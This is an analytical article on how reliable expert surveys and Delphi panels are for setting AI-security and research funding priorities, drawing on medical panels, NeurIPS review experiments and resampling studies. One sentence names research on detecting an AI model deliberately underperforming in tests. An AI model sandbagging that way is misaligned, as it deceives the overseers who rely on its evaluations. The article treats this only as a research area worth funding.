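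Multiplying the two scores also pushes some conventional security work far down the ranking. Access control and interface hardening, which includes restricting who can reach a model's internal parameters, came joint third on importance, with an average of 4.75, but ranked 44th on promise because its tractability was only 2.75. Protecting the supply chain of hardware and software came 41st for the same reason. These areas ranked low partly because respondents doubted that the budget in the question, $10 million over two years, would achieve much, so the ranking is not a guide for someone with $200 million to spend. O'Brien and colleagues put such areas in a separate table of longer-term opportunities, which is probably more useful to a government than the main ranking.

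The paper acknowledges its small sample and says readers should treat the results as "directional" and as "one piece of evidence among many, rather than as ground truth". Its recommendations are less cautious. The executive summary cites "strong expert consensus" to justify immediate funding for work including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, although two of the top three areas had only three importance ratings each. It also says that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and calls this a strong signal. But respondents rated about ten areas each on average, in fields they had picked themselves. If each area had an independent 30 per cent chance of scoring 4 or more on both scales, a person rating ten areas would find at least one 97 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 51 of 53 respondents would find one even if they weren't unusually optimistic.

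### Eighth or twentieth

Saeri and colleagues had many more raters, so stray answers were less of a problem, but the ranking still depended on what they asked and whom. Overreliance on AI, which covers emotional dependence on chatbots and misplaced trust in them, ranked 20th of the 24 risks on severity. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

Those rankings differ in both the question asked and who answered it. The severity ratings came from the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance, while the whole panel could vote on top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may seem more salient to people outside the field. Presumably, all non-specialists have seen someone trust a chatbot too much, but few have seen an AI-assisted cyberattack firsthand.

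The question also changed. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy, but not loneliness, dependence or weakened social ties. Experts who considered these the main harms of overreliance had no obvious place to record them on the scale, but could still name overreliance as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues also mention this possibility, but their published results don't separate the two explanations. Their data are public, so someone could check how the 111 specialists voted on top concerns. If the specialists also put overreliance near eighth place, the scale is the more likely cause.

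A similar mismatch affected the ratings of risks to AI systems' own welfare. The scale had no way to record harm to an AI, and experts' comments showed that they had struggled to apply it. Saeri and colleagues rightly left that risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it doesn't matter.

Each expert chose three top concerns from 24 risks, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8 per cent. The figure is low partly because there were so many options. An even spread would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, less than half the leader's share. The categories also split the vote. "Disinformation and influence" got 22.1 per cent and "loss of consensus reality", meaning the loss of a shared picture of the facts, got 21.6. A combined category would have had between 22.1 per cent, if the two groups of voters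 overlapped as much as possible, and 43.7 per cent, if nobody chose both, so it might have come first. Weapons and cyberattacks could also have gained from a merger with "dangerous capabilities", which Saeri and colleagues say overlaps with it in practice. Even allowing for these effects, the panel had no shared first priority.

The top risks in the severity ranking are just as hard to separate. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another), and weapons and cyberattacks tied at 3.49 on the five-point scale. The fifth-placed risk, false information, scored 3.44.

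Experts in the study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds safeguards. This result depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. The top level of the scale starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which equates one death with $100,000. An expert who thinks of a risk in terms of money will probably rate it catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than one who thinks of deaths. After a pilot test, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks and accept that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters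 do.

### A date that the panel never gave

Joinson and colleagues' list of technologies gives a date for the mainstream adoption of nearly every item, such as 2030–2035 for AI-written software. The research team drafted these dates with AI tools and edited the results. The panel never voted on them, although they look like the panel's forecasts because the report is built around a Delphi survey.

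The list's date for AI-written software, 2030, already looked late when it appeared. In the call for proposals that accompanied the report, CRANE (2026) told applicants that AI systems were "increasingly being used to generate software". *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, though a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The date could be defended on the grounds that DeepMind is only one laboratory, and that its code doesn't count because the list defines the technology as software that AI generates "autonomously". The wording is too loose to settle the matter, but a security researcher who took 2030 as the starting point would have treated an existing problem as a future one. Nobody asked the 44 panellists about the date, so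 none of this counts against their judgment.

### From the list to the money

Of the surveys here, CRANE most clearly led to spending. After the second round, AI technologies such as autonomous agents and AI-written software scored high on both the need for research and the potential for attackers to exploit them, as did quantum computing, driverless cars, brain–computer interfaces, digital identity and internet voting. Joinson and colleagues then held two workshops in London, one on AI with 21 people and one on robotics and automation with 19. Five people attended both.

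They drew seven themes and five research gaps from the workshop notes. They had Claude, an AI model, score how relevant each gap was to each theme, playing two imagined coders with different concerns. The two sets of scores had a Cohen's kappa of 0.953, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because both coders were the same model working from the same document, this shows that the model was consistent with itself and can't replace agreement between two people working independently. A human researcher checked the scores, and the resulting grid helped the organisers develop the funding call.

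In a June 2026 funding call, CRANE offered up to about £580,000 in grants of at most £50,000. The call had three themes: the integrity and origin of AI systems and their data, the security of robots and other physical systems, and decision-making shared between people and AI. CRANE wrote in the call that the trends report had "informed the topics". All three themes concern the subjects of the two workshops. The call left out quantum computing and internet voting, which had done well in the survey. It also left out brain implants, although the workshops had produced a whole theme on security inside the human body. AI did have strong support in the vote, and applicants could propose topics beyond the examples given. Still, the organisers' choice of two workshop subjects probably shaped the call more than differences in the panel's ratings did.

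Only full members of CRANE could apply for the grants, and CRANE's mailing list was a main route for recruiting the panel. Many of the people who rated the topics were therefore probably eligible. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small national field, and there is no evidence that anyone voted strategically. O'Brien and colleagues faced the same issue because they mostly invited researchers who had published on the areas under review. Their survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether respondents had favoured their own work, and they suggest that future surveys ask people to state their specialism.

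### What a funder can learn from such surveys

A funder can use these results to sort items into broad bands, provided enough people rated each one. The best-supported area near the top of O'Brien and colleagues' list is the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in AI models, such as a model deliberately underperforming in a test. Sixteen people rated it, with unusually close agreement, and it came sixth with a score of 18.59. The published variances give a rough 95 per cent range of 17.0 to 20.2 for that score. If every other score stayed fixed, the area could rank anywhere from about third to about sixteenth. It very likely belongs in the top third of the 76 ranked areas, but the data don't show that it deserves more money than the area in tenth place. The range doesn't account for any error that the 16 raters share.

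The written comments may be more useful than the ranks. One respondent warned that research on forecasting AI abilities could also help people build more dangerous systems. This is a reason to fund the top-ranked area carefully, and an average score could not convey it. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on dangerous capabilities said the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented people. A programme manager can act on this, and can check it by asking laboratories about their hiring.

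Severity ratings alone don't show where money would help most. Saeri and colleagues asked which risks were worst and who should deal with them, but not which measures would work or what they would cost, and they say that their priorities rest on perceived danger. Work on a very severe risk may be a poor use of a grant if nobody knows how to reduce that risk. O'Brien and colleagues came closer to a funder's question by asking about an additional $10 million, but the answers are still opinions about hypothetical programmes, mostly from people who might work on them.

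A funder learns nothing about the merits of an area that too few people rated, and repeating the survey with the same kind of respondent might not help. O'Brien and colleagues invited extra specialists in neglected categories, but privacy and four other categories still received no score. A funder who cares about privacy would do better to commission ratings from privacy researchers, paying them if necessary, and to have them rate some areas outside their field as a common basis for comparison.

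## Would a second panel choose the same priorities?

The four security surveys above each used one panel, so their results can't show whether a second panel would have agreed. Medical researchers have tested this by giving the same questions to several panels, partly because a panel's verdict can affect whether a patient has an operation. Medical panels usually judge narrower questions than security panels and have more data, so security panels would probably agree with each other less than medical panels do.

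### Medical panels run side by side

In the RAND appropriateness method, panellists rate from 1 to 9 whether a procedure would do a described patient more good than harm. Unless the panel is badly split, a median of 1 to 3 makes the procedure inappropriate for that patient and a median of 7 to 9 makes it appropriate (*SEaRCH™ expert panel process*). In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) set up three panels of nine experts for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. They drew the members at random from specialists nominated by medical societies. All three panels for a procedure rated the same cases.

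Two panels that approve nearly every case will agree on most of them even if each picks its few exceptions at random. The kappa statistic corrects for this. If p is the share of cases on which the panels agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

The formula also works backwards, so the last column below follows approximately from the other two.

| Verdict | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
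|---|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 | about 90% |
| Heart procedure necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 | about 55% |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 | about 54% |

The heart panels agreed about 95 per cent of the time on whether a procedure was inappropriate, but they classed so few cases as inappropriate that chance alone would have produced about 90 per cent agreement. The hysterectomy panels agreed much less often but had almost the same kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

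Panels can agree with a kappa near 0.5 and still differ greatly in practice. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures judged inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, presumably meaning that one panel's criteria gave twice the share that another's did. They concluded that the method could help compare groups of patients but should not by itself direct an individual patient's care. A funder choosing a single problem for a programme is more like a doctor treating one patient than a researcher comparing groups.

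A later review that Shekelle co-wrote, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), is more favourable. Whether a panel's reliability is acceptable depends largely on how much agreement people require. The research protocol *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases* labels kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and notes that medical panels rarely exceed that range, whether they meet in person or online.

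Duffield (1993) reported an apparently much better result in *The Delphi technique*. Two panels of nurses in New South Wales, all managers or involved in management education, considered 168 skills that a first-line nurse manager might need. The panels agreed on whether to keep or reject 156 of them (93 per cent). How far that exceeds chance agreement depends on how many skills each panel kept. Kappa would be 0.86 if each kept half, but only 0.25 if each kept 95 per cent, which is quite possible when organisers supply a list of sensible skills. Security agendas often start from a list of sensible topics too, so a high rate of agreement on which ones matter would be weak evidence of reliability.

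Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, randomly assigned 119 people to four online panels, two small and two large. The panels had to decide which of 11 features define "continuous quality improvement", a management approach in healthcare. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 out of 5. By the last round, the panels had 10, 10, 27 and 32 active members. Each panel judged between six and eight features important, but all four reached the same verdict on only five of the 11. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.36 across the four panels.

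Larger panels didn't always agree more closely. One of the panels of ten matched the panel of 27 on every feature, while the panels of 27 and 32 disagreed on three. Any cut-off will turn some small differences in votes into opposite recommendations. One more vote in the panel of 32 would have reversed its verdict on one of the three features, and two more would have reversed it on another.

Feedback and discussion narrowed the spread of answers within panels in 36 of 43 comparisons. But all four panels reached the same verdict on only five features in the last round, down from seven in the first. With only 11 features and some dropouts between rounds, the decrease could be due to chance. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that discussing the features until members agree brings a panel closer to what other panels would conclude.

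### Resampling a single panel

Running several panels is expensive, so some researchers simulate them from one by bootstrapping. A computer draws experts at random from the real panel, putting each back before the next draw, so some count more than once and others not at all. It calculates the result for this simulated panel, then repeats the process many times.

Organisers of small panels often rely on *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* (Akins, Tolson and Cole, 2005). The researchers had 23 of the about 100 experts in the United States who met their criteria rate 54 items on patient safety from 1 to 4. They generated 1,000 and 2,000 resamples and compared the averages with the originals. The averages barely changed, and the researchers concluded that a small panel of experts with similar training gives stable results.

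The averages could hardly have moved, because resamples of a panel centre on that panel's own average. For the first item, the original mean and the resampled mean were both 3.64. The standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.12, but the second figure is the standard error of the original panel's mean (0.57 divided by the square root of 23), not the further sign of stability that Akins and colleagues took it for. The original 95 per cent range for that item, 3.39 to 3.88, included the averages of 19 of the other 53 items. The study therefore shows that a panel of 23 can't put its leading items in order with any confidence, yet people use the study to support nearly the opposite conclusion. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, for instance, cites it while recommending 8 to 23 panellists, though the paper also calls it a single dated study.

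Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, criticised that study for extrapolating from 23 people to thousands. In a more useful test, they drew samples of between 15 and 90 experts from a panel of 91 who had scored 205 research ideas on newborn health. For each sample size, they compared 1,000 samples with the full panel in two ways. They counted the ideas that appeared in both top-20 lists, which would be about two by chance. They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the whole lists, which is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

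Samples of 15 experts typically shared 12 of the top 20 ideas with the full panel, samples of 55 shared 15, and samples of 90 shared only 16. The rank correlation reached 0.95 with 45 experts, but it covers all 205 ideas. A funder mostly cares about the top of the list, where about a quarter of the entries still differed from the full panel's. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their standard of stability, 15 shared ideas out of 20, was arbitrary.

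These figures compare a sample with the panel it came from. Two separate panels would agree less, because both would contain random error. If each had n members drawn from the same pool, the difference between their average scores would have the same variance as the difference between the pool's average and that of a single sample of n/2. So two panels of 30 should share about as many top ideas as a sample of 15 shared with the full panel, which was roughly 12 of 20. To share 15 of the 20, each panel would need about 110 members.

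In the same data, the 53 experts based in high-income countries and the 38 based elsewhere shared only eight of their top 20 ideas. By the reasoning above, random error alone should have left them with at least 12 in common. About 60 researchers and 30 non-researchers shared ten, which is closer to what random error would produce.

Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, resampled three much larger medical surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 usable respondents. On average, samples of 20 people gave exactly the same median rating as the full group for 68 per cent of items, samples of 40 for 76 per cent and samples of 60 for 81 per cent. Doubling the sample from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 participants for a survey of mixed groups, which is more than most Delphi studies have.

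### Why resampling is too kind

A simulated panel drawn from a real panel's members can include the same expert five times, but not someone whom the organisers never invited or who ignored the invitation. It also keeps the same questions, organisers and date. Manyara and colleagues used only first-round answers, so their simulated panels received no feedback that could have made them diverge.

Resampling one panel can understate how much a second panel's ratings would differ, because it misses differences between professional networks. Suppose each panel comes from a different network, and average ratings of an item vary between networks with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while individuals within a network vary by 1 point. The gap between the average ratings of two 25-person panels then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.3² + 1²/25)), or 0.51 points. Resampling one panel would give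 an estimate of 0.28. If both panels were enormous, that estimate would fall to almost zero, but the true standard deviation would still be 0.42.

*Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* cites earlier simulations as evidence for its own ranking by 42 experts. It argues that the simulations show opinions converging at 40 or more scorers, "ensuring stability and replicability". They can support a claim about another panel drawn from the same kind of people, but they can't show what 42 experts from other institutions and networks would have put first.

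### Two committees judging the same papers

The largest experiments in which a second group repeated an expert selection come from peer review. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Each committee assigned every paper an area chair and usually at least three reviewers, a group similar in size to the three or four people who rated some of the areas in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking.

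In 2014, both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers that completed the process, both rejected 101, and they split on 43. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report almost the same result for 882 papers in 2021, when each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 committees split on 23 per cent of papers, compared with 35 per cent if they had accepted papers at random, which gives a kappa of about a third.

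The disagreement rate fell to 16 per cent when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements over papers that an area chair had marked as borderline. But in 24 cases each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, so a funder looking at only one committee would have seen complete consensus.

The two committees agreed least on which papers to highlight. They picked 29 and 25 papers for the conference's highlighted talks and had only three in common, barely better than chance. These choices partly reflected how widely a paper would appeal, which may be more subjective than its quality. Choosing the top five priorities for a security agenda requires a similar judgment. The committees were much more consistent about rejections. If one turned down a paper, there was only about a 15 per cent chance that the other would accept it.

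Discussion hardly increased agreement between the two committees here either. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before reviewers had seen the authors' replies and discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards.

Most of the inconsistency seems to come from differences between individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into a part common to all the paper's reviewers, a part reflecting the reviewer's general harshness, and a remainder. After they removed harshness, half of the remaining variance was specific to the individual reviewer. When they simulated committees of three reviewers with that much individual variation, a second committee accepted about 63 per cent of the first one's choices. The real figure was about half, though with so few accepted papers the difference could be due to chance. *The Review Lottery* (2026) also simulated committees of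 three and reproduced the 23 per cent disagreement rate of 2021.

Committees also noticed different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that only about 35 per cent of the points raised by one committee loosely matched any point from the other. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. This is worrying for security, where much of a panel's value lies in spotting dangers that others have missed.

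Two panels can agree on a judgment that is wrong. In the checklist study, criticisms made by both committees were no more often correct, when checked against the papers, than criticisms made by only one. The check was imperfect because authors could add missing material to the final version, which would make a fair criticism look wrong. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between an accepted paper's score and its citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations, so the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

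These figures may slightly understate the reliability of a panel whose members all rate every item, because each NeurIPS paper had its own reviewers and differences in their harshness did not cancel out.

### Two countries judging the same technologies

The German repeat of Japan's 1992 technology survey is closer in subject to a security agenda, though neither survey was small. Japan alone sent more than 1,000 topics to about 3,000 experts. *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*, by Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, reports that the two countries' answers differed little on when technologies would arrive, but greatly on how important some of them were. In the joint report, *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994), the head of the Japanese institute said the countries generally agreed on both prospects and importance, and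 that their differences on individual technologies reflected each country's circumstances.

The two countries then ran a smaller survey together, with 405 Japanese and 459 German experts. This time both sides proposed topics, so neither was simply answering the other's list. Many of the forecast dates were close or identical:

| Development | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors that use living cells | 2019 | 2019 |
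| Understanding how neural activity relates to the forming of ideas | 2020 | 2020 |
| Microbes clean up heavily polluted soil | 2010 | 2003 |
| Household bins that sort all types of rubbish | 2013 | 2005 |
| Understanding how model animals' brains process information | 2013 | 2018 |

A gap of seven or eight years is large for something expected within 20, so "small differences" describes only the average. The German comments suggest that the date in the last row is later partly because respondents expected animal protection law to slow the research. Experts in the two countries could therefore have given different dates even if they understood the science equally well.

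Both countries ranked brain research as most important for science and artificial intelligence as most important for the economy. They differed greatly on the economic value of work on cancer and global climate change. Both could be right, because a technology can matter more to one economy than to another. An agenda may therefore not transfer well between countries, even if its dates do. The close agreement on dates may also be partly due to shared errors.

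### A pair of cybersecurity panels

In autumn 2014, an American project ran two Delphi studies at the same time to decide which cybersecurity concepts students should learn. Parekh, DeLatte and colleagues describe both in *Identifying Core Concepts of Cybersecurity*. One panel considered a first course in the subject, and the other considered what graduates should know when they start work. Between 15 and 22 experts on each panel answered each round, and they rated topics from 1 to 10 for importance, difficulty and how long they would stay relevant.

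The study did not test whether a second panel would choose the same priorities, because its two panels had different tasks and 29 of the 36 experts took part in both. When the first answers were "unexpectedly similar", the organisers asked the first-course panel to start again and concentrate on adversarial thinking, or reasoning about what an attacker might do. The final lists had 38 and 53 topics and looked quite different, partly because the organisers had deliberately steered them apart. The early similarity can't count as agreement between panels either, since most of the people were the same. Parekh and colleagues expect another panel to give similar ratings to the most important concepts and less similar ones to the rest, but they present this as a hypothesis for other studies to test. They also wonder whether more people from industry and government would have changed the results,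 because about 70 per cent of their experts worked at universities.

Unlike most of the other studies, the project had its experts write their own list, and a topic needed at least two nominations to get on it. Suppose one expert in ten would nominate a certain topic and 20 experts reply. The topic then has a 61 per cent chance of making the list. If two such panels work independently, there is a 48 per cent chance that only one will list it. The medical panels, the NeurIPS committees and the German survey all started with items supplied by someone else, so their agreement figures don't measure how much panels differ in choosing what to list. For a security agenda, where the aim is partly to find neglected problems, panels may differ most at this stage.

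A security funder with 40 willing experts could split them at random into two panels of 20 and keep the panels apart until both had finished. Each panel should write its own list before rating anything. Comparing the results would partly show, at little extra cost, whether a second panel would choose the same priorities. Medical researchers already plan some studies this way. The protocol for *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care*, for example, has two panels so that the organisers can check whether the results replicate. Random halves would still share the organisers' contacts, so a fuller test would have a second institute choose its own experts and write a new list from scratch.

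## Tests of panel methods on questions with known answers

Two panels can agree and both be wrong, so researchers test accuracy with questions whose answers they know and the participants don't. The participants are usually students and the questions usually come from almanacs, so the results are only a rough guide to how security experts would perform. Still, they are the best evidence on what each step of a Delphi study contributes.

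### What feedback does to an estimate

In 1968, Dalkey and his RAND colleagues asked groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After the first round, the students saw their group's median and quartiles and answered again. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51. In every group, the median improved on at least as many questions as it worsened. Feedback therefore helped on balance, but it did not improve the median on about six in ten questions.

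Reconsidering alone did not make answers more accurate. In each of two experiments, students answered 20 questions twice without feedback. Their median answer improved in 13 of the 40 cases and got worse in 16. Any improvement from a second round therefore seems to come from learning what the others think.

The students' answers converged much faster than they became accurate, and Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". An answer's distance from the group's median was the best predictor of whether students would change it, and by how much. Its distance from the truth had a much weaker effect.

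When panelists move toward the group's median, they can agree more without the median becoming more accurate. Suppose five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the truth is 45. If everyone moves halfway to the median, the answers become 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The spread has halved, so the panel looks twice as sure of itself. But the median is still 30, because it moves only if somebody's answer crosses it.

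An average can improve without anyone crossing it if the people who hold firm know more than the rest, as they generally did in Dalkey's experiments. Suppose five people who hold firm average 100, five others average 200, and the truth is 90. If the second five move to the group's average of 150, the new average is 125, which is closer to the truth. But if the truth is 210, the same movement makes the average worse. On a security panel, the people who hold firm may be the best informed or merely the most attached to their own research programme, and the organiser would see the same pattern of revisions either way.

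Agreement in the first round is a more useful sign of accuracy than agreement after feedback. Across the questions, the median's average error rose steadily with the spread of the first answers, although the link was weak for any single question (a correlation of 0.26). The link was stronger when Dalkey also considered the students' ratings of their own competence, averaged over the group. When that average was high, the median was typically off by about 15 per cent if the answers were close together, but by a factor of nearly five if they were widely scattered, though there were few cases of such scatter. After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than before, so an organiser who publishes only the final spread leaves out the better indicator of likely error.

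### Delphi against meetings, averages and markets

Two of Dalkey's experiments compared Delphi with group discussion. In one, two groups of five took turns answering by questionnaire and by discussion. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and the discussions on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other, 23 people received feedback and then talked in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the overall median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

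Dalkey also describes a doctoral study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups did better on 13, and groups free to work however they liked did better on two. Campbell then had all the groups meet to discuss a few of the forecasts. The discussions worsened seven of the Delphi groups' nine forecasts but improved six of the other groups' nine, so discussion seems to have helped groups that hadn't already exchanged views by questionnaire.

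Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of experiments that tested Delphi on questions with known answers. Delphi beat the plain average of individual estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, it won five, lost one and tied two. If the methods were equally good, a score of 12 to 2 or better would occur about once in 155 tries, and 5 to 1 or better about once in nine, so the evidence for Delphi is weaker against discussion groups than against simple averaging. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. They also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea in important ways, such as how much the panellists know and what feedback they receive.

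*Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) excluded two of those studies because they did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced Delphi's record against meetings to three wins and one loss. It also noted that a 1991 review by Woudenberg found Delphi only slightly better than unstructured discussion.

Their own experiment randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, nearly all with four to six members. Each group estimated ten percentages. For one of them, groups were told that 4.1 per cent of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and asked to estimate the share in 2000. Some groups met and talked. Others used the nominal group technique, in which people estimate alone, discuss, then estimate alone again. Others used a two-round Delphi with comments. The rest used a prediction market, in which people trade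 contracts that pay out according to the true answer, and the final price is taken as the group's estimate.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Significant differences from meetings, over ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on two |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | Better on one, worse on one |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | Worse on three |
| Meeting | 7.21 | – |

Over all ten questions, the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Only Delphi significantly beat the simple average of its members' first estimates. Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong had asked eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, to predict how the methods would rank. The specialists correctly put Delphi first and meetings last, but wrongly put markets second.

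The experiment's conditions favored meetings, because the students had no bosses in the room and knew much the same things. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do relatively better where members hold different information and rank affects who speaks. Both conditions are common on security panels, so the expectation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. The small gain over averaging is more useful to a funder with little money, because asking six people separately and averaging their answers captures much of what a more elaborate process would deliver.

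### A second round with thousands of experts

Japan's tenth national technology survey shows how experts, rather than students, revise their answers. In September 2014, 4,309 specialists gave their views online on 932 possible developments. In October, 1,933 of them looked at the results and answered again. Nobody knew when the developments would actually happen, so the survey can't show whether the revised answers were more accurate.

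Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the gap between the quartiles of the expected dates narrowed for about half of the topics. For about a fifth, the median date moved later, typically by two or three years. Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara (2015), in a Japanese conference paper on how experts' views converge, report that 85 per cent of individual answers about when a technology would first work stayed the same, 13.5 per cent moved towards the average and 1.8 per cent moved away from it.

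Fewer than half of the specialists came back for the second round, so some of the change could reflect who replied. Yokoo and Koshiba checked this by repeating the comparison with only the people who had answered both times:

| Share of topics where | Everyone in each round | Only people who answered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Technology works: median moved later | 22% | 16% |
| Technology works: median moved earlier | 6% | 8% |
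| Technology in use: median moved later | 25% | 17% |
| Technology in use: median moved earlier | 6% | 10% |
| Technology works: range narrowed | 41% | 38% |
| Technology in use: range narrowed | 57% | 48% |

The narrowing came mostly from people revising their answers, but this was less true of the move to later dates. Among all respondents, the share of topics that moved later exceeded the share that moved earlier by 16 percentage points for when a technology would work and 19 points for when it would be in use. Among people who answered twice, the differences were only 8 and 7 points. About half of the apparent move to later dates came from the change in respondents, because the people who stayed had already tended to give later dates in September.

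Respondents estimated the date when each technology would work. In the first round, the median dates given by those who later left and those who stayed were within a year of each other on only 49 per cent of topics. The medians for all respondents in each of the two rounds were that close on 72 per cent. Part of this difference is chance, since the leavers and stayers each numbered only about 30 per topic and many people answered both rounds. Yokoo and Koshiba found statistically significant differences between leavers and stayers on about a tenth of the topics. They concluded that a survey needs a high response to its second round to measure the effect of feedback. Earlier Japanese surveys had kept more than 80 per cent of their respondents.

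The Japanese leavers were not obviously dissenters. If anything, the people who stayed disagreed among themselves more. But *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, by Belton, Wright and colleagues, cites research by Humphrey-Murto and de Wit (2019) for the view that people with dissenting opinions are more likely to leave when many panellists drop out. On a small panel, this can create a false consensus. Suppose 8 of 12 experts want to make a topic a priority and the rules require 75 per cent support. The topic fails with 67 per cent. If three of the four opponents don't return for the next round, it passes with 8 votes out of 9, or 89 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. The Japanese check guards against this by recalculating the first round using only the people who answered the last one and publishing both figures, which takes almost no work.

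### What reasons add

Dalkey found no sign that a good argument moves Delphi panellists more than a number does, although many organisers feed back written reasons as well as medians on that theory. In one experiment, students whose answers fell outside the middle half explained them, and the organisers gave the group a summary. The reasons produced no more improvement than statistics did in a control group. In an earlier experiment that also used reasons as feedback, accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined.

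These results may not apply to experts. A student's reasons for a guess about telephones in Africa contain little that other students don't know, and Dalkey pointed out that none of the experiments had fed back hard information. A security specialist's reasons would be worth much more than another opinion if they included evidence new to colleagues, such as an incident in which a particular defence failed.

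In panels of up to 19 people, fear of overloading members with comments is not a good reason to leave out the arguments behind their answers. Belton and colleagues had 252 people recruited online answer ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events, such as whether the United States and China would resume trade talks. Each person then read 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, two-thirds of which disagreed with theirs, and could revise their own. They rated the workload at a median of 53 out of 100, about the same as for ordinary computer tasks. The rating didn't rise with the number of answers, although people shown 18 answers found the task harder when the reasons were varied than when they repeated the same point.

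Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, used a similar set-up with simulated groups to test whether people change their minds for the better. People changed their forecasts most often in the smallest and largest groups, but group size had no effect on how much the changes improved accuracy. Wright and Rowe (2011), in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, reviewed the research and concluded that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when a group's members are varied and the process protects minority views.

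Standard Delphi feedback does little to protect minority answers. Yokoo and Koshiba recall a Japanese survey carried out a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents had commented that a breakthrough could come early, but the combined result couldn't reflect their comments. The tenth survey's main analysis used the first round, before any convergence, partly to avoid losing such answers. Written reasons may be worth collecting when setting an agenda, even if they never improve the median, because they let a funder see what the minority knew.

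### Weighting experts by their record

A mean or median gives every expert equal weight. The best-known alternative, Roger Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions like those he used to measure shared error.

The organiser first writes ten or more seed questions in the panel's field, to which the organiser knows the answers and the experts don't. For a panel on software attacks, the organiser might ask how many of the flaws published last year attackers exploited within a month. For each question, an expert gives a low, a median and a high figure, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below, respectively. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45 per cent between the low figure and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the high figure,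 and 5 per cent above the high figure.

Call those four expected shares p and the observed shares s. The model measures the mismatch between them as

D = Σ s ln(s/p)

If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 2ND roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. It is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for an expert whose ranges repeatedly miss the true values.

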